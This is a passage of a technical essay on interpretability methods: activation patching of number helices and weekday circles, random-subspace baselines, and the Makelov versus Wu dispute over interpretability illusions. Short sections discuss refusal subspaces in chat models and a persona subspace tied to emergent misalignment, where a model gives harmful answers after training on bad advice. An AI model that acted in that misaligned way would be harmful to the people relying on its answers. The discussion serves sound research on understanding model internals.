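The helix's win over PCA could come from its subspace, spanned by the columns of C, or from the formula's choice of points within it, since PCA keeps the activation's own coordinates. One more patch would separate the two explanations. Let C⁺ be the pseudoinverse of C, so that CC⁺ projects any vector onto the helix's subspace, and let h̄ be the average activation over the numbers. The experimenter would insert

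h* = h̄ + CC⁺(h_clean − h̄)

This patch keeps the real activation's position in the helix's subspace and ignores the formula. Kantamneni and Tegmark already multiplied activations by C⁺ to plot the circles, but did not patch with the result. If this patch scored about 7.21 on addition, the subspace would account for the whole advantage over PCA, and the formula would be just a compact description of where the numbers lie. A higher score would mean that the subspace holds useful information that the formula misses. A lower score would mean that the formula's idealised positions work better than the model's own, which would be stronger evidence for the curve than anything published so far.

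### Removing the helix

To test whether addition needs the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark removed only its subspace from the activation at a. This damaged GPT-J's performance roughly as much as removing the whole activation.

After a least-squares fit, the residuals of the activations are uncorrelated with all nine terms. Projecting out the columns of C keeps only part of each residual, so no linear readout could then recover the number's size or its place on any of the four circles. Any other information left at this token is evidently not enough for addition.

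Without a comparison, however, it is unclear how special the helix is in this respect. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) includes a random control for another helix-like curve, which Llama 3.1 8B uses to track the number of characters in a line of text. Removing the three leading principal components that contain the curve greatly increased the model's errors in predicting line breaks, while removing a random three-dimensional subspace had little or no effect. But three random dimensions hold so little variance that this test is easy to pass. For the number helix, a more informative control would remove a subspace outside the helix with as much variance as the helix.

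### The helix of the sum at the final token

The model outputs its answer at the final token, "=". Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the same nine-term formula there, with the sum a + b in place of a. At some layers of GPT-J, patching in this fit restored the answer better than patching in 27 principal components. A larger fit of the same activation, which adds separate helices for a, b and a + b, also has 27 terms.

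The researchers see this as central evidence for the Clock algorithm, which they named after earlier work on small transformers. To add two numbers on a clock face, one turns the hand by the angle of the first and then the angle of the second. In GPT-J, attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, moves the helices of a and b to the final token. The multilayer perceptrons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits. The researchers suspect that the perceptrons use identities such as cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b), but they could not isolate that step.

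The helix's advantage over 27 principal components at the final token is less impressive than its advantage over nine at the first number. The activation at the final token varies with both a and b, and PCA has to represent all of that variation, whereas the helix is fitted to the answer and so averages over every problem with the same sum. In late layers, inserting something close to the average activation for "62" should raise the logit of 62, whatever curve the averages lie on. The right comparison would be with the top nine principal components of the 199 average activations, one for each sum from 0 to 198.

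The fit is also weaker in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama may use additional algorithms, perhaps because it has a different type of perceptron. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) later ran causal tests of Llama's arithmetic.

In a newer study, *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) added random subspaces and patched real coordinates instead of fitted points. They studied the same three models at the final token. For each of many quantities, such as a, the sum or the carry, they found the directions that separate the average activations of its values. They fitted several kinds of curve inside this probe subspace and kept the directions that the best-fitting curve occupies, at most five. They replaced the activation's coordinates in these directions with those from another problem and measured how much the logit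 of that problem's answer rose. They then subtracted the average rise from patching five random subspaces of the same dimension.

The table gives the remaining rise on addition, averaged over six main quantities and five layers.

| Model | Directions of the curve | Whole probe subspace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 1.68 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.62 | 3.09 |

Patching the curve's directions has a larger effect than patching random ones in all three models, but only about half the effect of patching the probe subspace that contains them. The random baseline is easy to beat, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, because it matches the number of dimensions but not the variance within them.

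Replacing the coordinates along the curve's directions with their average lowered GPT-J's accuracy on addition by only 1.2 points at layer 4, but by 39.0 points at layer 14. This difference is consistent with the finding that attention brings the numbers to the final token around layers 9 to 14.

A plain helix was the best-fitting curve in only two of 1,457 fits across quantities, models, layers and ways of preprocessing the activations. A ribbon, which is a helix whose radius changes with the number, was best in 1,208, and a torus, which combines two circles of different periods, was best in 230. This is only weak evidence against Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix, because theirs has four periods and the helix tested here had one.

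The results for the sum are harder to reconcile with the Clock account. Kumar and colleagues removed the subspaces of a and b from the activations and checked whether the curve for a + b still had an advantage over a smooth polynomial. That advantage shrank in seven of the ten cases they could judge, so much of the sum's apparent helix may come from a and b themselves. This is expected for at least the linear term, since a model that stores a and b along the same line has their sum without further computation.

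## Drawing and matching random subspaces

Kumar and colleagues acknowledged that their random baseline was easy to beat. How easy it is to beat depends mostly on the dimensions of the activation and the subspace, so an experimenter can work this out before running anything. The experimenter can also use the same calculation to find what a harder baseline would have to match.

### Drawing the subspace and placing the result

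To compare a fitted subspace with random ones of the same dimension k, the experimenter takes these steps:

1. Fill a matrix of d rows and k columns with independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one.
2. Make the columns orthonormal, for example with a QR decomposition. The result is a random basis P.
3. Patch with P at the same layer and token, on the same pairs of prompts, and record the average effect.
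4. Repeat this S times, with a new matrix each time.
5. Count how many of the S random effects are at least as large as the effect of the fitted subspace, and call this number b.

The normal distribution in step 1 is the same in every direction, so it favours no subspace over any other. The p-value is (b + 1)/(S + 1), the probability of ranking at least this high if the fitted subspace were just one more random draw. Both counts include an extra 1 for the fitted subspace itself. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(S + 1), which is 1/2 for a single draw, 1/20 for 19 draws and 1/100 for 99. Each draw requires only forward passes, so there is seldom a good reason to stop at one.

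An experimenter who chooses settings to suit the fitted subspace must also choose them to suit each random one. The choice of layer matters a great deal. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) projected activations onto a single random direction and trained a classifier to detect a concept from that one number. Averaged over layers and 11 tasks, its accuracy was 66 to 68 per cent in the four models they tested, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. At the best layer for each task, its accuracy was 87 to 95 per cent. Reporting the fitted subspace at its best layer and the random subspaces at a fixed layer would give the fitted subspace a large advantage from the choice of layer alone.

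Even with a small p-value, the model may make no use of the fitted subspace on ordinary inputs.

### The effect to expect

Let δ = h_s − h_b be the displacement between the source and base activations, and let g be the gradient of the measured score with respect to the activation, evaluated at h_b. For changes small enough that the score is approximately linear, whole-state patching changes the score by about gᵀδ, and subspace patching changes it by about gᵀPPᵀδ.

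Averaging over random subspaces requires only the average of the matrix PPᵀ. No direction is special, so this average must be a multiple of the identity matrix. The diagonal entries of PPᵀ always add up to k, so each of them averages k/d. It follows that

average of gᵀPPᵀδ = (k/d) gᵀδ

average of ‖PPᵀδ‖² = (k/d) ‖δ‖²

A random patch has k/d of the first-order effect of patching the whole state (first line) and moves the activation by about the square root of k/d of the full distance (second line). For a plane in a 4,096-dimensional activation, these shares are 0.05 per cent and 2.2 per cent. If patching the whole state has a first-order effect of 8 logits, patching a random plane has an average first-order effect of 0.004 logits.

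Individual draws vary widely around this average. If c is the cosine of the angle between g and δ, the standard deviation is about √(k(1 + c²))/(cd) of the whole effect. With c = 0.1, that is 0.35 per cent for a plane, or seven times the average. About 45 per cent of random planes then move the score in the wrong direction. The effects are still tiny, so any plane that contains a fair share of the displacement, and to which later layers respond at all, easily beats a uniformly random one.

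The same formulas apply to removing a subspace if δ is replaced by −h. They are less reliable for large patches, where the response is no longer linear. The baseline they predict is no longer negligible when k is a large fraction of d. In the study of prior-data fitted networks, for example, the random subspaces had a third of all dimensions and carried up to 39 per cent of the full effect.

### Large ratios over random subspaces

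Several papers from 2026 report that their subspaces outperform random ones by factors in the hundreds. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, studied how chat models refuse requests. They wrote requests in five categories, such as copyright violations and deception, and ran each with an instruction to comply and with an instruction to refuse. For each category, they took the plane spanned by the first two principal components of the differences in activation. They then removed this plane from the activation and measured how much the model's preference between the words "REFUSE" and "COMPLY" changed, in log-probability. The table gives the average size of this change over the last 12 layers.

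| Model | Category's own plane | Another category's plane | Random plane | Own plane relative to random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 | 319 times |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 | 198 times |
| Mistral 7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 | 147 times |

The dimensions alone explain much of the size of these ratios. With d = 4,096 and c = 0.1 as before, a plane that carried the entire first-order effect would have about 400 times the effect of the average random plane. The experiment rules out that removing any two dimensions would have done the same, but it gives no reason to think that the plane for copyright has anything to do with copyright. The relevant comparison for that is in the second column, where the advantage shrinks to between 4 and 9 per cent. Sharma and colleagues similarly conclude that the categories share a large part of their representation and are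 hard to change independently.

They also measured the overlap between subspaces, which is the average squared cosine of the angles between them. It is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. The expected overlap between a random plane and any fixed plane is k/d, and the measured values of 0.0005 and 0.0006 agree with this. Because the expected overlap is so small, dividing a measured overlap by it is a poor way to judge how much two subspaces have in common.

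In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studies emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model to give harmful answers on many topics after training on bad advice about one. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B read the same responses twice, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a careful speaker. The differences in activation gave a four-dimensional "persona" subspace for each of four topics. The subspaces for different topics overlap by 0.513 on average, 657 times the random value of 4/5,120, but subspaces for writing style, built in the same way, overlap across topics by 0.801. The shared persona subspace overlaps with the shared style subspace by 0.182, over a hundred times the random value. Nadaf treats this as evidence that the two are largely distinct, which is reasonable because an overlap of 0.182 leaves most of the persona subspace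 outside the style subspace. An overlap a hundred times the random value is therefore weak evidence that two subspaces are largely the same.

The control in Nadaf's intervention has the same weakness. Removing the persona subspace from the activations throughout training on bad advice cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same rank changed nothing. But the model may not use the two subspaces equally, and the control doesn't account for this. As in Dalili and Mahdavi's removal test, removing so few random dimensions could hardly have changed anything. Removing the persona subspace also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach. A more informative control would be a subspace unrelated to personas whose removal blocks that behaviour equally well.

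Random subspaces are a more serious test when they are large. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B a few descriptions paired with the words they define, followed by a new description. They found a subspace of about 1,180 dimensions, out of 8,192, by looking for directions in which the activations agree from one layer to the next. They then corrupted part of the prompt and patched in this subspace from the intact prompt. At the best layers, the patch recovered 88 to 98 per cent of the log-probability that the right word had lost, depending on which part they had corrupted.

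By the formulas above, a random subspace of this size carries 14 per cent of the first-order effect and moves the activation by 38 per cent of the full distance. Xu and colleagues tested sizes from 64 to 2,048, and their subspace beat random ones of equal dimension at each size. Removing a random subspace had only a small effect, even at 2,048 dimensions, which takes away a quarter of the activation's squared length. Removing the fitted 1,180 dimensions lowered the log-probability of the right word by more than 1 at some layers, cutting its probability to less than 37 per cent of its previous value. This is much better evidence than a comparison of planes, because the random removals are also large disturbances.

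Comparison with a random subspace still leaves the role of variance open. Xu and colleagues concede that their method favours directions of high variance, so a random subspace of equal dimension holds less of what distinguishes one prompt from another. In a further test, they deleted everything outside the subspace. With a random subspace of 1,180 dimensions, this discards 86 per cent of the squared length, so the model would be unlikely to work well. The leading 1,180 principal components would be a fairer baseline in both tests.

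### Matching the size of the edit

The simplest way to strengthen the baseline is to give the random edit the same length as the fitted one. If R is a random basis, the experimenter inserts

h_b + λRRᵀδ, with λ = ‖PPᵀδ‖/‖RRᵀδ‖

The matched random-subspace baseline moves the activation the same distance as the original intervention, but in a random direction. It tests whether any disturbance of that size would have changed the answer as much.

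The multiplier λ can be large. If a fitted plane holds half of the squared displacement in 4,096 dimensions, λ is typically about 32. In the random plane, the patched activation then moves about 32 times the distance needed to reach the source's coordinates, so the edit is a push in a random direction rather than a copy of anything from the source run. A random vector of the right length, such as Dalili and Mahdavi used for months and weekdays, serves the same purpose.

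At this length, single draws become unreliable. With c = 0.1, the average effect is still under 2 per cent of the whole state's first-order effect, but the standard deviation is now about 11 per cent, so a single draw can look like a useful or harmful intervention by chance.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026) ran into this problem in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, which asks how models keep apart the values that one object has in different contexts, such as a cup that is blue in reality and green in a painting. In Qwen2.5-3B, they fitted a vector by subtracting the average activation for one context from the average for the other. Adding this vector to the activation made the model switch to the other colour in 48 per cent of cases. They then tried 20 random directions of the same length, choosing the best strength for each from the same options as for the fitted vector. The random directions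 scored between 16 and 58 per cent, with an average of 40. At least one did better than the fitted vector, so the p-value cannot be below 2/21, or about 0.1.

In a separate check, three single draws under the same protocol scored between 2 and 57 per cent. Comparison with just one draw could have made the fitted vector look far better than chance or somewhat worse, so Steele and colleagues used the range of all 20 draws as their reference.

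They also tried patching along a single direction. The direction between the two averages switched the colour in 58.3 per cent of cases, and so did a random direction. Over three seeds, the two directions averaged 59 and 56 per cent respectively. By the k/d formula, a random direction should carry almost nothing in a model with 2,048-dimensional activations, so such a high baseline suggests a problem with the procedure. Steele and colleagues attribute it to the full size of their edit, which they say leaks the other colour through any direction. Whatever the cause, the tie is more informative than most results that beat a random subspace, because without it 58.3 per cent would have looked like moderate success. A direction they trained with DAS reached 88.3 per cent.

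Matching the length also lowers the published ratios. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined why the same steering vector works on some prompts and fails on others. Their cylinder is a set of coordinates for possible edits to the activation on one prompt, and is unrelated to the helix of numbers. For each prompt, they optimized steering vectors under 20 different length limits to make the model produce a chosen sentence. The first principal component of these vectors became the axis of the cylinder, and the next two became the plane perpendicular to it. They then moved the activation to points all over the cylinder and recorded the loss, which is lower where the chosen sentence is more probable.

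The control used the same loss and the same limits on length, but random directions for the axis and the plane. These are the results for Gemma 2B at layer 9:

| Measure of the loss | Optimized directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the cylinder | 38.72 | 39.80 |
| Standard deviation over the cylinder | 3.43 | 1.16 |
| Range along the axis | 6.05 | 1.59 |
| Range around the axis | 0.51 | 0.07 |

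The optimized cylinder has three to seven times as much structure as the random one. This control doesn't support Gao and colleagues' conclusion that only semantically meaningful directions can produce such structure, because the search for the optimized directions used the same loss that the experiment then measured, which gave them an advantage unrelated to meaning. Directions optimized for an arbitrary sentence might show just as much structure. The range around the axis is also small, at about 1 per cent of the average loss.

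### Matching where the activations vary

A random vector of the right length mostly points in directions where activations hardly vary, and changes in those directions may not affect later layers. The next baseline therefore draws random planes inside the span of the leading principal components. If the rows of W are the m leading components, the experimenter draws a random basis R with m rows and k columns and patches with P = WᵀR. This keeps the region of activation space fixed and varies only the plane within it.

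The derivation above also applies with m in place of d. Patching a random plane inside five components produces 40 per cent of the first-order effect of patching all five, and moves the activation about 63 per cent as far. For any one pair of prompts, the share of the squared displacement that lies in the plane varies between planes, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. If the displacements of different pairs spread evenly over the five components, every plane holds about 40 per cent of the squared displacement summed over pairs.

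The weekday circle of Engels and colleagues lies in a five-dimensional space spanned by five components, so random planes drawn from that space are its natural baseline. If the circle's plane carried the whole effect of the five components, it would beat the average random plane by a factor of only 2.5. If the random planes were drawn from all 4,096 dimensions, the factor would be 2,048. A small advantage over planes drawn from the five components can therefore be stronger evidence than a much larger advantage over planes drawn from all 4,096 dimensions, and ratios from different baselines are not comparable.

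For the number helix, the equivalent space is spanned by the 100 components that Kantamneni and Tegmark kept before fitting. Eight random dimensions of that space would carry 8 per cent of the effect, so they would still be a weaker baseline than the nine leading components.

A related baseline matches the share of variance. The experimenter draws the columns of the initial matrix from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations, makes them orthonormal, and keeps only subspaces whose share of the variance is close to the fitted subspace's. If the base and source prompts are independent draws from the same set, the difference between their activations has twice the covariance of the activations themselves. Subspaces with equal shares of variance then also produce edits of equal average squared length, without a multiplier.

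Two planes can have the same variance even if one varies with the weekday and the other with the wording of the prompt. To exclude this, the experimenter can match the variance of the seven average activations, one for each day, instead of the variance over all prompts. Matching fails for a subspace spanned by the leading principal components, because no other subspace of that dimension has as much variance.

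### Matching the fit and the rest of the activation

The baselines so far compare a fitted subspace with unfitted ones. To measure what the fitting alone contributes, an experimenter can run the same search on shuffled labels. They assign the weekdays to random corners of the heptagon, repeat the PCA and the circular probe, and patch with the resulting plane. This keeps the data, the formula and the flexibility of the fit the same but destroys the order of the days.

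The seven days can be ordered in 5,040 ways. Rotating or reflecting the heptagon doesn't change the fitted plane, so only 360 of these orders are distinct, and the smallest attainable p-value is 1/360. All these planes lie inside the same five principal components, which makes the test similar to the previous baseline. The twelve months have almost 20 million distinct orders.

The inserted values matter as much as the plane. The shuffled helix of Kantamneni and Tegmark also put each number in the wrong place. To test the subspace alone, the experimenter should copy the source run's real coordinates in the shuffled plane. The equivalent for DAS is to repeat training with shuffled target answers.

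Xu and colleagues used shuffling to decide how many dimensions to keep. They shuffled the order of the concepts separately at each layer, so that "moon" at one layer lined up with "raisin" at the next, and repeated this 500 times. This preserves the covariance within each layer and destroys only the agreement between layers. They kept the 1,180 dimensions where the real agreement exceeded 95 per cent of the shuffled values. But for the patching, they used uniformly random subspaces. Subspaces from the shuffled data would have been a stricter test, since they come from activations with the same variance.

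The last thing to match is the part of the activation outside the subspace. Engels and colleagues replaced it with its average over the task's prompts, and a random plane must get the same treatment:

h̄ + RRᵀ(h_s − h̄)

The earlier invented example shows how much the treatment of the rest of the activation can matter. The circle patch reduced the original answer's lead from 3.5 to −2. Patching a random plane would keep the lead at about 3.5 if the rest of the activation were left unchanged, but would bring it to about 0 if the rest were averaged. Compared with the first random patch, the circle appears to lower the lead by 5.5, but 3.5 of that comes from erasing the original day, which would happen with any plane when the rest is averaged. Only the remaining 2 is due to the circle.

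### Random directions with a learned strength

A random subspace is a weak baseline only as long as the rest of the intervention is fixed. Ordinary linear steering adds αd to every activation h, where d is a direction that represents a concept and α is a fixed number. Hsu and colleagues made the strength depend on the activation by replacing α with c·h plus a constant, and trained the vector c and the constant separately at each layer. They used only ten example prompts with the desired completions for each task, and kept d fixed.

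They tested this on 11 tasks, such as translating into another language or reasoning step by step without being told to. For comparison, they replaced d with a random direction at every layer. The table gives the average accuracy over all tasks, in per cent.

| Model | Concept direction, fixed strength | Random direction, fixed strength | Concept direction, learned strength | Random direction, learned strength |
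|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.1 | 32.0 | 86.5 | 72.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.4 | 35.6 | 88.0 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8 | 24.7 | 83.6 | 63.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.3 | 22.9 | 58.9 | 46.5 |

Random directions rarely worked with a fixed strength. Learning the strength roughly doubled their accuracy and made them competitive with the concept directions on six of the 11 tasks. In Qwen, a random direction with a learned strength did better than the concept direction with a fixed one. A single arbitrary neuron at each layer worked about as well as a random direction.

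In Llama 3.1 8B, the learned part has 4,097 trained parameters at each of 32 layers, or about 131,000 in total, which gives it far more freedom than its description suggests. These parameters can encode when to push and how hard. The push happens at every layer and every token, so later layers can respond to it many times. The direction d therefore matters less, but the concept directions still kept an average lead of 12 to 22 points.

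When testing a circle, an experimenter might tune the radius of the inserted point for each prompt or train a small network to choose the angle. The random planes then need the same tuning or training on the same examples. Otherwise, any advantage the circle shows over them may come from that extra fitting.

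## How an unused subspace can appear to have an effect

A subspace can beat all of these baselines even if the model doesn't normally use it to reach its answer. Makelov and colleagues explained how this happens and called it an interpretability illusion. Other researchers accept the mathematics but dispute the word "illusion".

### A mixture of two directions

Patching along a direction changes the output only if the two runs differ along that direction and later layers respond to changes along it. The illusion arises when a direction combines two components that each meet only one of these conditions. The disconnected component varies with the concept but does not affect later layers. The dormant component would affect later layers if it changed, but it has the same value on all natural inputs. Patching either component alone therefore has no effect on the output. Patching along their combination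 can change the output because the difference between the runs in the disconnected component also shifts the dormant component from its usual value.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The first unit is disconnected, because its output weight is zero. The second has an output weight of 2 but is dormant, because its activation is always zero. The third carries the signal. Suppose the base input is 1, the source input is 5, and we patch along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2.

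1. The base activation (1, 0, 1) has the coordinate 1/√2 along this direction, and the source activation (5, 0, 5) has the coordinate 5/√2. The difference is 4/√2.
2. Multiplying the direction by this difference gives (2, 2, 0).
3. Adding this to the base activation gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

The patch has produced the source's output exactly, without touching the unit that normally carries the signal. Other patches between the same two inputs give these results:

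| Patched subspace | Hidden activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |
| Plane of the first and second units | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| All three units | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching the whole plane of the first two units does nothing, even though the plane contains the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The plane also contains (1, −1, 0)/√2, and patching along that direction has the opposite effect, so the two effects cancel.

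The mixture can be unequal. If the patched direction makes an angle α with the disconnected direction, patching moves the dormant part by cos α sin α times the difference between the runs. This fraction peaks at one half when α is 45 degrees and is still 17 per cent at 10 degrees, so a slight tilt is enough to produce an effect if later layers respond strongly to the dormant part.

### A tilted plane with a circle in it

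Makelov and colleagues also give conditions for subspaces of higher dimension. The subspace must overlap sufficiently with a disconnected subspace that varies with the concept, and with a dormant subspace that can produce the desired output when it takes unnatural values. The simplest way to build one is to extend an illusory direction with directions that barely vary with the concept, because these contribute almost nothing to the patch. So wherever there is an illusory direction, there are larger illusory subspaces too. Their appendix describes the starting point as the direct sum of a disconnected and a dormant direction, but a subspace that contains both in full would have no effect, like the plane in the table, so the starting point has to be a single direction that mixes the two.

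Their toy network can be extended to circles, which they did not study, by replacing each hidden unit with a plane. Plane A holds a circle of months, with January at (1, 0) and April at (0, 1), and later layers do not use it. Plane B is always at (0, 0), but later layers multiply it by 2. Plane C holds the same circle as A, and later layers use it directly. The output is the point 2B + C.

Let a₁ and a₂ be the axes of A, and b₁ and b₂ the axes of B. A plane tilted halfway between A and B has the basis (a₁ + b₁)/√2 and (a₂ + b₂)/√2. Between January and April, the activation in A moves by (−1, 1). Patching the tilted plane moves the activation by half that displacement, (−0.5, 0.5), in A and by the same amount in B.

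| Patched subspace | Plane A | Plane B | Plane C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0), January |
| Plane A | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0), January |
| Tilted plane | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (0, 1), April |
| Planes A and B | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0), January |
| All three planes | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1), April |

Whole-state patching moves nothing into B, because B has the same value in both runs. Only the tilted patch does.

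The tilted plane would look convincing in an experiment. The months form a perfect circle in it, with 71 per cent of the original radius. A sweep like the one by Engels and colleagues would also succeed, because any point inserted into the tilted plane, even one between two months, produces an output at the same angle.

A random-subspace baseline can't reveal the problem. On average, patching a random plane reproduces almost none of the effect of patching the whole state, so the tilted plane would easily score higher. Giving the random edits the same length would hardly help, since few of them point into B. The PCA baseline can fail too. Suppose the experimenter patches a component that contains only A and B, while C reaches the output by another route. The two leading principal components then span A, and patching them does nothing. Comparing the tilted plane with A and B together exposes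 the problem, because patching both also has no effect.

Fitted curves are fairly safe from the strict form of this illusion. A plane in which activations never vary contributes nothing to any principal component, so the weekday circle of Engels and colleagues and the number helix of Kantamneni and Tegmark cannot extend into it. A weaker form is possible if activations in B vary for reasons unrelated to the concept. A circular probe may then give weight to B to cancel out noise in A, and the patch would change the activation in B as well. DAS carries the main risk because it can choose any direction and searches for whatever changes the output.

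### Name positions in GPT-2

To find the illusion in a real model, Makelov and colleagues used GPT-2 Small and prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues had already found the parts of the model that solve this task. At the last token, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 add a signal to the residual stream that indicates whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers, mostly 9 and 10, use this signal to pick the other name. The multilayer perceptron in layer 8 sits between the two groups but contributes little to the task.

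Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train one direction in the 3,072 hidden neurons of this perceptron and another in the residual stream after layer 8. Each patch came from a prompt with the two names in the opposite order. To rule out memorisation, they tested the directions on names, objects, places and a sentence template not used in training.

Their main measure is the percentage of the right name's logit lead over the wrong name that a patch removes. At 100 per cent the two names have equal logits on average, and above that the wrong name has the higher logit. They also counted how often the model predicted the wrong name after the patch.

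They split each direction into a part that affects the output of later weights and a part that doesn't. The split is exact for the perceptron, because its output matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. In the residual stream, every direction affects at least one later head, so the researchers used the 192 dimensions that feed the queries of the three most important later heads.

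| Patched part | Perceptron: lead removed | Perceptron: wrong name | Residual stream: lead removed | Residual stream: wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Part that later weights respond to | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Part that later weights ignore | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

In the perceptron, patching the trained direction removes almost half of the lead, although patching all 3,072 neurons slightly increases it. Removing the part of the direction that the output matrix ignores eliminates most of this effect. The direction's two parts have lengths of about 0.75 and 0.65, close to the equal mixture that works best in theory. In the residual stream, the trained direction keeps almost all of its effect after the same removal. It also has a larger effect than the whole activation,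 so that comparison is not enough to diagnose a dormant pathway, because the training objective alone can inflate a learned effect.

Two other results support the residual-stream direction. Makelov and colleagues used the attention scores of the three later heads to calculate the direction that shifts attention most strongly between the names. Its cosine similarity with the trained direction is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors in this space. They also found that output along the trained direction depended on the order of the names only for the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as the source of the position signal.

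In the most telling experiment, Makelov and colleagues replaced the perceptron's weights with random ones, scaled to give outputs of the same size. They trained a direction in this random perceptron and added to the real perceptron's output only the change caused by patching that direction. This reduced the lead even more than the original patch did. A random perceptron has learned nothing about names, so the effect must depend on the perceptron's place in the model, between the heads that write the signal and the heads that use it.

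The illusion also occurs in large subspaces. Patching a 100-dimensional subspace of the perceptron removed 62 per cent of the lead. The researchers then split each of its 100 basis vectors into the two parts and patched the 200-dimensional subspace that these parts span. The larger subspace contains the original one, but patching it removed only 17 per cent, just as patching the plane of the first two toy units had no effect. In the residual stream, the same step changed the figure only from 190 to 200 per cent.

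### Facts in GPT-2 XL

A second experiment tested whether patching along one direction could change a fact, for example by making GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Makelov and colleagues took 40 pairs of facts from eight relations. For each pair, they trained a direction in the hidden neurons of a perceptron at the last token of the subject, and they repeated this across layers. Patching along these directions often swapped the answer. Patching only the part of each direction that the output matrix responds to did not, and patching all the hidden neurons had a negligible effect.

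They connected this to ROME, a method that edits a fact by adding a rank-one matrix to an MLP layer's output weights. In layers 20 to 35, they could closely imitate ROME's edits by moving activations along a single direction. They scored each edit by how much of the remaining probability the new answer gained. When they removed the part of the direction that the original weights ignore, every score was below 0.001. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the model had stored the fact in that layer. Other researchers had already found that ROME can work in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored.

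### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, see these results as discoveries about how networks represent information. Five of the seven authors had developed DAS. Wu and colleagues argue that activations naturally vary in directions that have no effect through later weights, so a direction the network does use to represent information may also have a large component with no such effect.

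One example is the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output weights map to zero, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which changes the output. Patching along only the second part raises the output from 1 to 1.8, whereas patching along the full direction raises it to 5. By this check, the third unit's effect would also count as an illusion.

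The calculation uses (0, 0.4, 0.2), which has length about 0.45, but the patching formula needs a vector of length one. Rescaling the vector closes the gap, giving a patched activation of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the gap larger, which is incorrect. However, the rescaled check also fails to flag the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The toy network has only one output, so the only part of any direction that affects it lies along (0, 2, 1). The example therefore shows that the check can't be used to separate genuine directions from illusory ones in this network, but not that it rejects genuine ones.

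It works if the component under test contains only the first two units and the third lies outside it. The output weights then respond only to the second unit's part of (1, 1, 0)/√2, and patching that part has no effect. This is the situation in GPT-2, where the real signal bypasses the perceptron through the residual stream. Whether the effect counts as an illusion therefore depends on where one draws the component's boundary. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, and in an appendix they rotate the axes of the toy network so that the illusory direction becomes the one that carries the signal. In a real model, such a rotation would have to mix perceptron neurons with the residual stream, which they consider unprincipled because the parts of a model have different functions.

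Alternatively, the perceptron may really contain two subspaces for name position whose effects cancel on ordinary inputs. The two would have opposite effects, like (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2 in the toy network, so if only one were patched, they would no longer cancel. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, but they find it implausible. They argue that almost every perceptron between two parts of a model that exchange a signal should contain such a pair, and that it would be surprising if all of them took part in the computation. The experiment with random weights supports their view.

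Wu and colleagues make a stronger argument about the evidence. They regard a direction that changes 4.2 per cent of the answers as a failure to find anything, since they typically see much higher rates and reached about 85 per cent in one earlier study. They also warn that the share of the lead removed can be misleading. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes half the lead but changes almost nothing. The right name's average lead in GPT-2 is much larger, though, at about 3.5 logits, or odds of 33 to 1, and removing 46.7 per cent of it lowers the odds to about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several parts of the model usually share a task, so changing one of them may not be enough to flip the answer.

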